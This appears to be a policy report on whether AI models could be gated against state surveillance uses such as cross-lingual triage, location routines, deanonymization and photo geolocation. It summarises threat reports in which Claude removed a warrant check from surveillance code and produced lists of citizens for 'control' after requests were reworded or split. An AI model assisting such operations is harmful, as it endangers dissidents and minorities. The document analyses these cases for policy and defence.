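All three teams beat the target in every condition, and Agarwal and colleagues' system had the top score in all but Kazakh text. It limited compounding errors by keeping several possible translations. For each sentence, it combined translation programs and word tables to estimate the probability that an English search term was relevant. If three sentences each had a 30 percent chance of matching "vaccination", it gave the document a 66 percent chance of matching ($1-0.7^3$). A single translation might have missed the word all three times.

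The English-speaking reader in the middle helped less than one might expect. If this reader removed half of the false alarms in the medium row above but also threw out a tenth of the relevant documents, the score would gain 0.05 from the first change and lose 0.075 from the second. In a test on Lithuanian, Schwartz and colleagues combined people's judgements of the summaries with the software's scores, which raised the text score only from 0.643 to 0.656. Perfect judgements would have raised it to 0.731. Having a person check the output is therefore a weak safeguard if that person sees only an English summary.

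### Results from 2025 and 2026

The language barrier in search has almost gone for widely spoken languages. *NeuCLIRBench* (Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues, 2025) compared search methods on 10 million Chinese, Persian and Russian news articles. It scored them using nDCG@20, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most valuable documents are near the top of the first 20 results. The best method was Rank-K, a reranker based on Alibaba's open-weight model QwQ.

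| Method | Chinese | Russian | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search on English machine translations | 0.439 | 0.400 | 0.447 |
| Rank-K, English query | 0.655 | 0.636 | 0.671 |
| Rank-K, query in the documents' own language | 0.653 | 0.642 | 0.659 |

Rank-K did about as well with an English query as with one that a person had translated into the documents' language. Putting all three languages into one ranked list is harder. On that task, Rank-K scored 0.506 on the original articles and 0.539 on English machine translations of them, so translating the documents first can still help.

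Retrieval works less well in smaller languages. In *AfrIFact*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested how well embedding models find the sentences in a health document that support or refute a claim. The highest-scoring model, AfriE5, averaged 0.222 in ten African languages and 0.298 in English. For Tetun, spoken in Timor-Leste, *Cross-Lingual Information Retrieval in Tetun for Ad-Hoc Search* (2026) reports that translating the query with Google Translate generally gave better results than asking a language model to translate it without examples.

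Translation quality depends heavily on how much text in a language the model has seen. In the round-trip test by Burkert and colleagues, German averaged 0.88 and Fijian 0.29, and scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of a large public archive of web pages. *Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021) cites a similar finding that search quality in the MATERIAL programme depended much more on the amount of training data than on how closely a language resembled English. But Maltese reached 0.74 with very little web text. Burkert and colleagues suggest that curated translations help, since Maltese is an official EU language.

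The gap is also closing quickly. The average score for ten low-resource languages rose from 0.33 for the oldest models tested, from 2024, to 0.51 for the newest, from June 2026. The best recent models reached about 0.74. These scores may understate how well the models work for an analyst, because the round-trip test also requires them to write in the foreign language, which was harder than translating from it in the Arabic tests.

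*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports another round-trip test that bears on uplift. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 out of 100 on high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones, where the next-best model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B, scored 64.4. A user whom Google refused access could switch to other tools for Russian or Chinese with little loss of quality, but would get much worse translations for a small language. A gate would therefore have the most effect on small languages, whose speakers also have the fewest other translation tools.

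Writing one report from many documents is still difficult. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to write short English reports from Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian news. Human assessors wrote the questions that a good report should answer, an average of 16 per topic. The best system answered about 23 percent of them, counting only answers that the cited articles supported. A limit of 2,000 characters per report restricted what any system could include. Longer reports covered more but were more likely to contain invented information.

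### The price of a million summaries

Summarising documents one at a time is an easier job, and it is now very cheap. The following estimate uses the million Arabic news articles that Lawrie and colleagues collected for the contest, and assumes that:

- each article has 545 tokens, the collection's average (tokens are the word fragments by which providers bill);
- the instructions add 100 tokens per article, and each English summary takes 80 tokens, or about 60 words;
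- the provider charges 1 US dollar per million tokens read and 5 dollars per million written, which are round figures and not any one company's prices;
- the articles are already digital text, the model writes no hidden reasoning, and there are no bulk discounts;
- a linguist needs 3 minutes to read an article and write the same summary, costs 50 dollars an hour and works 2,000 hours a year.

The model reads 645 million tokens and writes 80 million:

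$$645 \times 1 + 80 \times 5 = 1{,}045 \text{ dollars}$$

That is about a tenth of a cent per article. The linguists need 50,000 hours, or 25 years of one person's work, and cost $2.5 million. If all 1,214 linguists the FBI had in the early 2000s could read Arabic and did nothing else, they would finish in about a week.

Even if the model cost ten times as much and linguists worked three times as fast, the machine would still be about 80 times cheaper. Hidden reasoning makes more difference than most other choices. It improved translation in all 27 comparisons that Burkert and colleagues made, but providers charge for it as output, so 1,000 tokens per article would add 5,000 dollars. Cost also depends on the language, because some models break unfamiliar scripts into many more tokens. The same Khmer text can cost about six times as much with one provider's system as with another's, even at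 the same price per token.

The estimate assumes that the two sets of summaries are equally good, which may not be true. If the model flags 2 percent of the articles and linguists read those in full, again at 3 minutes each, the reading takes 1,000 hours and costs 50,000 dollars, nearly 50 times as much as the model. Checking is now most of the expense of careful triage, and an intelligence service that does not care whether it accuses the wrong people can skip it.

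### Why triage is hard to define as a controlled item

Document triage is harder to gate than voice matching, which can be recognized by a recording and a question about who is speaking. Triage has only text as input and output. It consists of translation, search and summary, and a model that could not do these would be of little use to anyone. This is extreme entanglement, since the capability to be withheld is made up entirely of capabilities that everyone else should keep.

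Even research for intelligence agencies does not produce a separate item that a government could put on a control list. IARPA counts among MATERIAL's results Marian, an open-source translation framework which it co-founded, and Paracrawl, a tool it funded for collecting translated sentences from the web. In the RAGTIME contest's sample request, an imaginary archaeologist asks for a report on the architecture of Machu Picchu. The software would follow the same steps if a user asked for a report on the organisers of a strike.

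Surveillance differs from other document sorting in its corpus, scale and purpose, but each is a poor basis for restricting access. A model trained to refuse private letters or intercepted calls could also refuse human rights lawyers working with leaked police files, and a ministry could get around the refusals by removing the headers that show where its documents came from. Blocking particular languages would be easier to enforce, but a block on Uyghur would deny translation to Uyghurs as well as to the police who watch them.

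A provider can measure scale more easily, by counting documents. Law firms preparing for a trial and newsrooms with a large leak would also exceed any reasonable limit, so the provider would have to clear them individually. But a security service could stay under the limit by running the first search on its own computers with a free embedding model and sending only the top few hundred documents to the commercial model for reranking. It could also rerank them itself with an open-weight model such as QwQ.

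Purpose is the most important difference, but a rule about purpose is a use restriction, not a capability gate. The narrowest gate would combine all three criteria and apply when a user asks the model to sort the writers of a large batch of private messages by religion or politics. A ministry could get around it by asking which letters complain about local officials, a question that a town council's complaints staff might ask every week.

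## Inferring a person's routine from scattered data

Unlike document triage, pattern-of-life inference is about how people live. Some of the evidence is numerical, such as phone locations, and researchers have analysed it with ordinary statistics for well over a decade. The rest is posts, chats and photographs, which used to need a human reader. General models have changed the analysis of this material much more than the analysis of numerical data.

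### From location records to a routine

A phone's raw record is a list of times and positions. The software first has to separate the periods when the owner stayed somewhere from the periods of travel. A simple rule counts a stop whenever the phone stays within, say, 200 metres for 20 minutes, but one bad reading can make it split a night at home into two stops with a false trip between them. *Toward a Data Processing Pipeline for Mobile-Phone Tracking Data* (2025) simulates days of noisy data with one reading a minute, in which positions are typically off by about 25 metres and occasionally by 250, and some readings are missing.

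The software then groups the stops into places and labels them. The place where a phone spends most nights is probably home, and the place where it spends weekday mornings is probably work, though this rule would swap the two for a nurse who works nights. Qin, Verkasalo and colleagues (2012), in *Patterns, Entropy, and Predictability of Human Mobility and Life*, found such places in smartphone data by dividing the day into fixed time slots. The software can use a map to label other places, but the reason for a visit may remain unclear. A person who stops at a school could teach there, study there or be dropping off a child.

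Most people's movements are regular enough to reveal their routines. *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution* cites an analysis of 90,000 phone users, most of whom had between 5 and 20 groups of related places. It also cites an estimate, from the records of 50,000 people, that even a perfect method could predict someone's location at most 93 percent of the time. Actual programs may fall well short of that limit, but a short script can handle the request from the start of this report to find where each phone is at night and during the workday.

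The next step is to look for contacts. *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets* (2017) describes how Crandall and colleagues inferred friendships from social media check-ins, assuming that friends turn up in the same places more often than strangers do. The assumption is reasonable, although strangers also turn up in the same places very often.

### How often strangers coincide

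Suppose that a city has a million phones and 1,000 phone towers, and that a security service knows which tower each phone used in each hour. It is interested in a woman who makes 60 one-hour stops in a month. If people were spread evenly over the city, about 1,000 other phones would be on the same tower at each stop, so any given stranger would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of sharing it. The chance that the stranger shares at least one of the 60 stops is

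$$1-0.999^{60}\approx 0.058$$

That comes to about 58,000 people, none of whom has anything to do with her.

People are not spread evenly. Suppose 20 of her stops are at a railway station on weekday mornings, 5,000 other people use the station regularly, and each of them has a 10 percent chance of being there in the same hour as her on any given morning. The table shows how many strangers coincide with her by chance.

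| Hours shared in the month | Strangers from the whole city | Users of the same station |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 58,000 | 4,400 |
| At least 2 | 1,700 | 3,000 |
| At least 3 | 33 | 1,600 |
| At least 4 | 0.5 | 660 |

Suppose she has 20 real contacts, each of whom shares at least four hours with her. If the service flags everyone who shared at least one hour with her, it flags all 20 along with about 62,000 strangers, so about one flagged person in 3,000 is a real contact. Requiring four shared hours removes nearly everyone in the middle column but leaves 660 fellow commuters, so about 3 percent of the people flagged are real contacts.

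The service can improve on this by giving less weight to busy places. Two phones on a village tower at 3 a.m., when only ten phones are in range, are much better evidence than two phones at a station at 8 a.m. More precise positions also help, because a tower may cover a square kilometre and the two people may never have been in the same building. But even perfect positions do not show why two people met, so a dentist could be mistaken for a co-conspirator.

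Real data has the same imbalance between pairs who know each other and pairs who don't. Hsu, Shahabi and colleagues (*TraXion*, 2026) trained a neural network on movement data and used it to predict which users of Foursquare, an app for recording places visited, had linked their accounts. The 7,456 users in the Tokyo data form about 27.8 million pairs, of which 48,047, or 0.17 percent, have a link. For each real link, the test drew 100 unlinked pairs, and the network ranked the real one in the top ten 78 percent of the time. Random guessing would do so about 10 percent of the time. This is a strong result, but the full data has 577 unlinked pairs for every linked one, rather than 100, and a link in an app does not prove that two people have met.

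### Flagging a change of routine

Software that has a model of someone's normal week can flag departures from it. IARPA, which ran the MATERIAL translation programme, also has a programme for this, called HAYSTAC (Hidden Activity Signal and Trajectory Anomaly Characterization). *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023), a statement from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, describes HAYSTAC's aim as modelling movement around the globe and raising alerts about "concerning anomalies".

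Nobody has a large collection of real movements with the suspicious ones labeled. HAYSTAC's teams therefore simulate the daily activity of a whole population, insert some unusual activity, and challenge other teams to find it. IARPA's *HAYSTAC* (2025) sets targets of identifying 80 percent of anomalous activity and generating activity so normal that only 10 percent of it is detectable. It names Deloitte Consulting and Novateur Research Solutions as the main contractors. IARPA planned a four-year program but later cut the last phase from 12 months to 8.

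The agency describes the programme partly as privacy research. It says that knowing what normal movement looks like makes it possible to distinguish anomalous movement from movement that "maintains an expectation of privacy". This distinction is uncomfortable because innocent people often change their routines. Someone who starts chemotherapy, an affair or a second job will look anomalous, and may have more reason than most to want privacy.

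Public results suggest how hard it is to detect changes in a person's routine. *NUMOSIM* (Stanford, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight weeks in the lives of 200,000 people in Los Angeles, using a model trained on a US travel survey. Each person has a schedule of visits for purposes such as home, work, eating out and religion. The first four weeks are normal. In the last four, the researchers changed a few people's schedules, either once, such as by adding a single visit to an unfamiliar place, or repeatedly, such as by making a monthly visit weekly.

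Only 381 of the 200,000 people are anomalous. Hsu and colleagues' network did best of the six methods they compared, with an average precision of 0.58 for finding anomalous people and 0.195 for finding the individual anomalous visits. The next-best method scored 0.15 and 0.08. Average precision is higher when true anomalies are nearer the top of a system's list. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking of the people scores about 0.002. At its best threshold, the network's performance was equivalent to finding 65 percent of the anomalous people with 65 percent of its flags correct, which would mean finding about 248 of them and wrongly flagging about 133 other people.

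An agency should expect worse results on real people. *IBAD* (2026) criticises the simulated anomalies for not capturing genuine shifts in behaviour. Hsu and colleagues also trained their network on artificial anomalies of the same type as those in the test, which an intelligence service looking for an unknown plot could not do. Researchers from Novateur, the HAYSTAC contractor, co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent check.

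A general language model adds little to these steps. Hsu and colleagues tested their network against Mobility-LLM, which is built on a pretrained text model, on predicting where Tokyo users would go next. The correct place was among the network's first ten guesses 38 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for Mobility-LLM, although Mobility-LLM was better at predicting when they would go. Language models may be more useful for producing fake movement data. *TrajGenAgent* (2026) uses one to generate people's trajectories and tests whether anomaly detectors can tell them from real ones.

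### Four points single out most people

Location records often carry a random number in place of the owner's name. The best-known evidence that this offers little protection is a 2013 study by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues. According to MIT News' *How hard is it to 'de-anonymize' cellphone data?*, they used 15 months of records from 1.5 million phone users in a small European country. Each record gave only the tower a phone was using and the time to within an hour. The researchers picked users at random, drew random points from each user's records, and checked whether any other user's records contained the same points. Four points were enough to single out 95 percent of the users picked, and 11 were enough for all of them.

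The measure is now called unicity:

$$\text{unicity}_p=\frac{\text{traces that } p \text{ random points single out}}{\text{all traces}}$$

A rough calculation shows why four points are usually enough to single out one person. If one person in 100 shares each of your four points, and sharing one doesn't make sharing another more likely, the expected number of other people who share all four is $1{,}500{,}000 \times 0.01^4$, or 0.015. The calculation exaggerates how identifying the points are, because real movements are less independent than this. Your neighbours, for example, tend to use the same shops and trains as you. Blurring the data gives only limited protection. When the researchers widened the time window to 15 hours, or the location to 15 neighbouring towers, they could still single out half the people.

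The study did not attach a name to any trace, though people often cite the 95 percent as the share of phone users whom anyone could identify. Naming a person would require outside knowledge of where that person was at four particular times. The study's points also came from the same records it was searching, as *Spatio-temporal techniques for user identification by means of GPS mobility data* points out, so they always matched exactly. A snooper working from memory or social media would get some times and places wrong, and the phone might not have contacted a tower at those moments.

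Actual attacks have been much less successful. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) reports that the best of seven leading re-identification methods identified only 20 percent of users in a test. Home and work addresses are the most useful clues because they are easy to look up. According to *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, someone who knew users' home and work addresses could identify up to 35 percent of them from the two cell towers they visited most.

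The figure also varies by place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75 percent of people in Shenzhen, and that more points raised this only to about 80 percent. Many phones there made few calls and so left few traces.

A more basic objection is that people look unique in a sample because others with matching records were left out of it. Khaled El Emam and others therefore estimated that only about 1 percent of people would be unique in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the argument on three months of location records from a million people. With two known points, 86 percent of people were unique in a sample of 200,000. El Emam's method predicts a fall to 30 percent in the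 full million, but the share fell only to about 70 percent. With four points, it was still 98 percent.

Farzanehfar and colleagues estimate that four location points would single out 93 percent of people in a country of 60 million. The lower bound they prove is only 22 percent, but it rises to 87 percent with five points. The proof assumes that people move independently, which is not true of couples or school classes, though the effect may be small in a whole country. The objection that people can be singled out only in small datasets is therefore much weaker. It is still uncertain how often a real snooper can get four correct points.

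### Posts, accounts and photographs

Language models can infer facts about a person, including places and times, from ordinary posts and pictures. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 worked out that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

Researchers tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They first read the comments themselves and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, including location, occupation, age and income. They then asked each model to do the same. GPT-4's first guess matched their answer 85.5 percent of the time overall, and 86 percent of the time for location, 72 percent for occupation and 63 percent for income. GPT-4 had neither the forum names nor the search engines that the researchers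 could use. The researchers estimate that the models cost about a hundredth as much as people and took about a 240th of the time.

The answers counted as correct were the researchers' judgements, which the users had not confirmed, so a guess could match the researchers' answer and still be wrong. The comments also came from forums chosen because people talk about themselves there. But the experiment is three years old, and GPT-4 is far behind current models. Removing names and places from the text also proved a weak defence. GPT-4 still guessed the location correctly 55 percent of the time after a commercial tool had removed them.

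An investigator who knows that a pseudonymous writer is a nurse in Melbourne still needs a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether AI can find one. In the simplest experiment, the researchers gave an AI agent a description of a person, based on that person's posts, and told it to search the web and identify them. The targets were 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. The agent correctly named 226 people, named the wrong person in 25 cases and otherwise mostly gave no answer. At 1 to 4 dollars per profile, trying 10,000 accounts would cost 10,000 to 40,000 dollars.

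They then built a system to compare large sets of accounts, which works much like document triage:

1. A language model summarises each person's posts into a profile of interests, work, places and habits.
2. An embedding search finds the closest candidates.
3. A language model reads the candidates and picks the best match, or none.
4. The system ranks its matches by confidence, so that the user can keep only the safest ones.

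The table shows the share of people the system matched correctly when the researchers set it strictly enough that 99 percent of its matches were right. The older method adapts a well-known attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public reviews.

| Task | Accounts to search | Language models | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
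| Match one user's posts in different Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match one user's Reddit posts from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about 33% | almost 0% |

This is a large improvement over earlier software, although Lermen and colleagues say that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. The results in the middle row depended heavily on what people revealed. Those users' profiles contained only opinions about films, and about half the users had mentioned just one film in both profiles. At 90 percent precision, the system found 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

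These success rates probably overstate how often the agent would identify people who are trying to hide. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't being careful, and two halves of one account are more alike than two accounts that a person keeps apart. A better test of real anonymity used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly, as far as the researchers could judge. In the other 22 cases it refused or gave no answer.

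Photographs can reveal where a person has been. In *Where on Earth?* (2025), a benchmark for locating photographs, the researchers removed any coordinates stored in the image files, so AI models have to rely on clues such as road markings, sign styles and vegetation. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) cites a test on 50 private selfies in which OpenAI's o3 was far more accurate than people without training. The sample was small, and trained investigators would have been a tougher comparison. *Where or Who?* (2026) reports that "photographer leakage" can reverse benchmark rankings, which suggests that some systems partly recognise who took a picture rather than where it was taken.

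A dated post or photo that reveals a place provides the same kind of data point that de Montjoye and colleagues sampled at random. An investigator who collects four of them for a named dissident may be able to identify that person's phone in a supposedly anonymous dataset, and can then see where the person slept, worked and visited over months. A language model speeds up the collection, while ordinary software can match the points to a phone and extract the routine.

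The model can also compile its inferences into a dossier. Lermen and colleagues cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which AI agents searched public sources and built comprehensive profiles of 88 percent of their targets, for use in deceptive emails. A well-written dossier can hide how uncertain its parts are. Suppose it relies on an account match that is 90 percent reliable, and on a location and an occupation inferred as accurately as GPT-4 did in 2023. If the errors are independent, all three are right only about 56 percent of the time ($0.90 \times 0.862 \times 0.716$), and the reader can't tell from the prose which are wrong.

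### Controlling the model or the data

A developer has almost no capability to withhold when it comes to location records, because the analysis consists of counting and grouping. A refusal would inconvenience a transport planner and delay a security service by perhaps an afternoon. Even the more advanced tools are small and specialised. Hsu and colleagues' network has about 18 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in under five days, and its code is free to download. A general model did help to build it, by choosing the settings for successive training runs through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. But this was ordinary programming, and it would look the same if the network were meant for predicting deaths in intensive care, which is another of its uses.

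Account linking needs a language model, but Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking it, since each step resembles harmless summarising, searching or ranking. Their LinkedIn experiment used Google's embeddings for the search, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to pick a candidate and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to check it, so a user can divide the job among companies that each see only a part. The final check is the easiest part to recognise, because the model has to decide whether two profiles belong to one person, but a shop merging duplicate customer records needs the same kind of decision.

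A gate is more likely to stop someone who makes the whole request at once, such as by asking who wrote a set of posts or which street a photo shows. *Where on Earth?* proposes training models to decline requests for fine-grained locations and keeping audit trails of searches. A user could still learn that a photo looks like southern Portugal, but not which street it shows. Journalists who check war footage would need an exception, and a determined user could still break the request into pieces. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier study of the Anthropic interviews in which Li got past the safeguards this way.

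The alternative is to control the data. A simple script can work out where a dissident sleeps from records of where their phone has been, but no model can do so without those records. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how fast outsiders can download user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. Farzanehfar and colleagues suggest that regulators might ban the uncontrolled release of individual location traces, even without names, and have researchers use systems that give stronger privacy guarantees. Such rules work whatever software is used to analyze the data, and they don't restrict the model's other capabilities, such as translation and programming.

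Access controls work least well against governments, which can order phone companies to hand over records and can buy location data from brokers. Restricting access to the model would not stop a government from analysing those records. It might slow the reading of posts and photographs, where the model saves an investigator hours of work. The size of the delay would depend on how well free alternatives perform. In Staab and colleagues' test, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 got 66 percent of the attributes right.

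## How state surveillance operations have used general AI models

Much of the public evidence on governments using general models for surveillance comes from the companies that run the models. OpenAI and Anthropic look for misuse on their own services, ban the accounts responsible and describe some of the cases in threat reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the fullest account of surveillance. It covers operations by people linked to the Chinese, Iranian and Malian states and by commercial spyware vendors, all of which Anthropic disrupted between January and July 2026. The operations broke Anthropic's usage policy, a use restriction that forbids surveillance and profiling without consent.

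Whether a capability gate would have stopped any of these operations depends largely on whether the model analysed people's data itself or wrote software that did so elsewhere.

### Mali: software for 25 million SIM cards

A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used the model to design and program a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and a language model writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters.

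According to Anthropic, the platform can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, so buying a new one no longer hides a caller. It also infers secret meetings, flags people who use encryption, sends alerts about people on watch lists and matches individuals against the national biometric registry. Anthropic gives no error rates for these functions. If the platform compared one voice with a recording from each of 25 million SIM cards, a false accept rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 25,000 false matches. Like any search for people who were in the same place, the inference of meetings can mistake fellow commuters for people who are meeting.

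Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. The consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the part of the platform that writes dossiers, and set the platform to keep data indefinitely. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

Gates on voice matching and pattern-of-life inference in Claude would not have detected this work. Claude wrote the software, but the analysis ran on local models on the agency's own premises, so no intercepted call had to pass through Anthropic's service. Anthropic could have trained Claude to refuse to write code for comparing voices, but a bank's call centre needs the same code. The request to remove the warrant check was a much clearer sign of what the platform was for, and a filter for such requests would enforce a rule about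 purpose. Anthropic's description of the case mentions no refusals. Anthropic banned the consultant from Claude, but the ban did not shut down the platform.

### China: dossiers on religious leaders

In the second case, a group of accounts that Anthropic links to the Chinese government used Claude to do the analysis for dossiers on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exile organisations and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Some targets were private citizens.

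One operator ran four streams of work at once. Claude translated and summarised material in several languages and filled in Chinese-language templates. The templates had fields for the target's activities related to China, any scandals, and *zhuashou* ("grab handles"), a party term for leverage that officials can exploit. The operator also collected birth dates, immigration dates and the floor plans of religious buildings.

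This work is cross-lingual document triage that ends in a report. Anthropic writes that the unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. In its fuller account of the case, Anthropic more cautiously describes one operator who did the work of a team. Even 2,000 investigations a month would be about 90 per working day. One person would have about five minutes to check each of them, so most mistakes in the dossiers would go unnoticed.

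It is hard to see what a gate could have withheld here, since a newspaper preparing a profile of a cardinal also wants translations, summaries and a list of scandals. Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case either. The operator's wording was more revealing than the task. The prompts included instructions to adopt "China's standpoint" and to label Falun Gong an "evil cult", and one user disclosed being an information security officer for the Chinese state. A safety classifier, a separate program that screens requests, could look for such language, but the next operator could ask for "controversies" instead of grab handles.

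### Syria: recruiting informants without speaking Arabic

Another operator, who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic, used Claude to spy on Uyghurs in Syria. The main targets were Uyghur armed units that had recently joined the new Syrian army and that China classes as terrorists. Anthropic describes work that covered the whole chain from collection to recruitment:

1. Separate software copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels.
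2. Claude turned the messages into structured Chinese-language records, linked people's accounts across platforms and mapped their networks.
3. It profiled people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator looked specifically for targets with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could use as leverage.
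4. It drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the deception for errors.
5. It formatted the results, probably for a case officer.

The operator offered people money to report on the armed units. Anthropic calls this an attempt and does not report that anyone accepted. Claude declined several requests, including some for covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas, but helped at every stage after the first.

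Gates would have made more difference here than in Mali, because the messages did pass through Claude. A gate on linking accounts or locating people could have interrupted the second step and a separate effort to find particular Uyghur businesses in Syria, though the operator could have done some of that work with other tools. Claude probably helped most in the fourth step, by letting someone who knew no Arabic keep up a conversation for days. No gate on the three capabilities would restrict that step, which is mostly interpreting that aid workers and refugees also need.

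The operator could not independently judge the Arabic and relied on the model that wrote it to check it. Many models tested in early 2026 still wrote formal Arabic when asked for a dialect, so the messages may have been less convincing than the operator thought.

### Iran: 155,216 tweets and 39 accounts

Anthropic also banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked Iranian units. The first claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude as an analyst, ran a social network analysis over 155,216 tweets, and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor.

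A computer can map who interacts with whom by counting interactions, but judging which posts express opposition takes a person or a language model. A model can now read all of the roughly 160,000 tweets for about 16 dollars, assuming 100 tokens per tweet and a price of 1 dollar per million tokens read, as in the earlier estimate for Arabic news.

The second unit, based in the city of Qom, used Claude to do its engineering work. Its main product was a Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and harvested people's identities from social networks. Claude also helped to build a program that identified people from their phone numbers, another that unmasked users of a messaging service, and a fake web page for stealing national ID numbers. Both units sent data to a central system called Arman. Its file on each person had a tab labelled "action" and fields for their beliefs, criminal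 record and social media accounts.

Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, roughly as an access control on profiling would. But Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many of the requests for surveillance software. Once the Qom unit had a working extension, the unit could use it to collect identities without asking Claude to identify anyone.

### Rewording and splitting requests

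In another Chinese case, Claude refused a user's request for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the state's term for suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The measures included stopping people from submitting petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning and monitoring their movements. Anthropic says that in a related case Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

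Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious direct requests from an Iranian operator who was building spyware and phishing pages for use against other Iranians. The safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the project into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions, which is called a decomposition attack. These requests were for malware, so the refusal rate is weak evidence of how often Claude would refuse to analyse someone's posts.

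A narrow gate might have worked best against S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. An account run by or for the company gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating. These requests closely resemble the one form of triage a provider could plausibly define, which is sorting the writers of a large batch of messages by religion or politics. But 25 posts is a small batch, so the gate would have to add up requests over days or weeks. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, while the surveillance platform was still in its pilot stage.

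### Proposals and progress reports

OpenAI's cases involve less analysis and more office work. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes two cases whose operators used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another US company. One was "Peer Review", an apparent surveillance operation from China. Later that year, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI had banned a user who wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe". The probe would supposedly scan sites such as X, Facebook and Reddit for political, ethnic and religious content on behalf of a government client.

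A second user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. The system would perform pattern-of-life inference on a large scale, but the user asked only for a proposal and gave ChatGPT no bookings to analyse, so a gate on that capability would not have applied. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone built either system.

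Other users asked ChatGPT directly about people. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information and did not identify the funders or the organisers. In both cases, the users learned little that they could not have found with a search engine.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a partial refusal by ChatGPT. A user asked for the concept of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but none on collecting it. Refusing to help with collection is a sensible limit, although the storage advice would still be useful to a service that already had the posts.

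Many of these users should not have had accounts. OpenAI does not allow access from China, and the users it caught there hid their location with VPNs. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but Iranian propagandists got around this with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. An access control that relied only on a customer's stated country would be just as easy to evade.

### What the companies cannot see

These cases show what is possible, but they are poor evidence of how common state surveillance use is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity, not typical misuse. OpenAI called its 2025 findings on China a "limited snapshot" that pointed to individual users rather than large-scale adoption by institutions. A year later, Anthropic concluded that states were fully integrating AI into their security bureaucracies, partly because one Chinese state security bureau had used Claude to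 write a manual on using AI for surveillance. State use may have grown during that year, or the two companies may have detected different kinds of users.

Nobody knows how much surveillance the companies failed to detect. They are more likely to catch careless users, such as those who paste in official templates or mention their employer. An intelligence service that wrote short, neutral requests might never appear in a threat report. The reports also over-represent countries such as China and Iran, where any account breaks the access rules, whatever it is used for. A report on misuse would leave out an agency that used a model as its contract allowed.

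Attribution is uncertain too, because companies have to work out who is behind an account. Anthropic has high confidence that the Iranian units belonged to the domestic security apparatus, but only low confidence that the operator in the Syrian case was a contractor rather than state security itself. Outsiders cannot read the conversations, and each company has an interest in appearing vigilant. The S2T case has some independent support, because the behaviour matched a product brochure that journalists had found in leaked Colombian military files and described in 2023.

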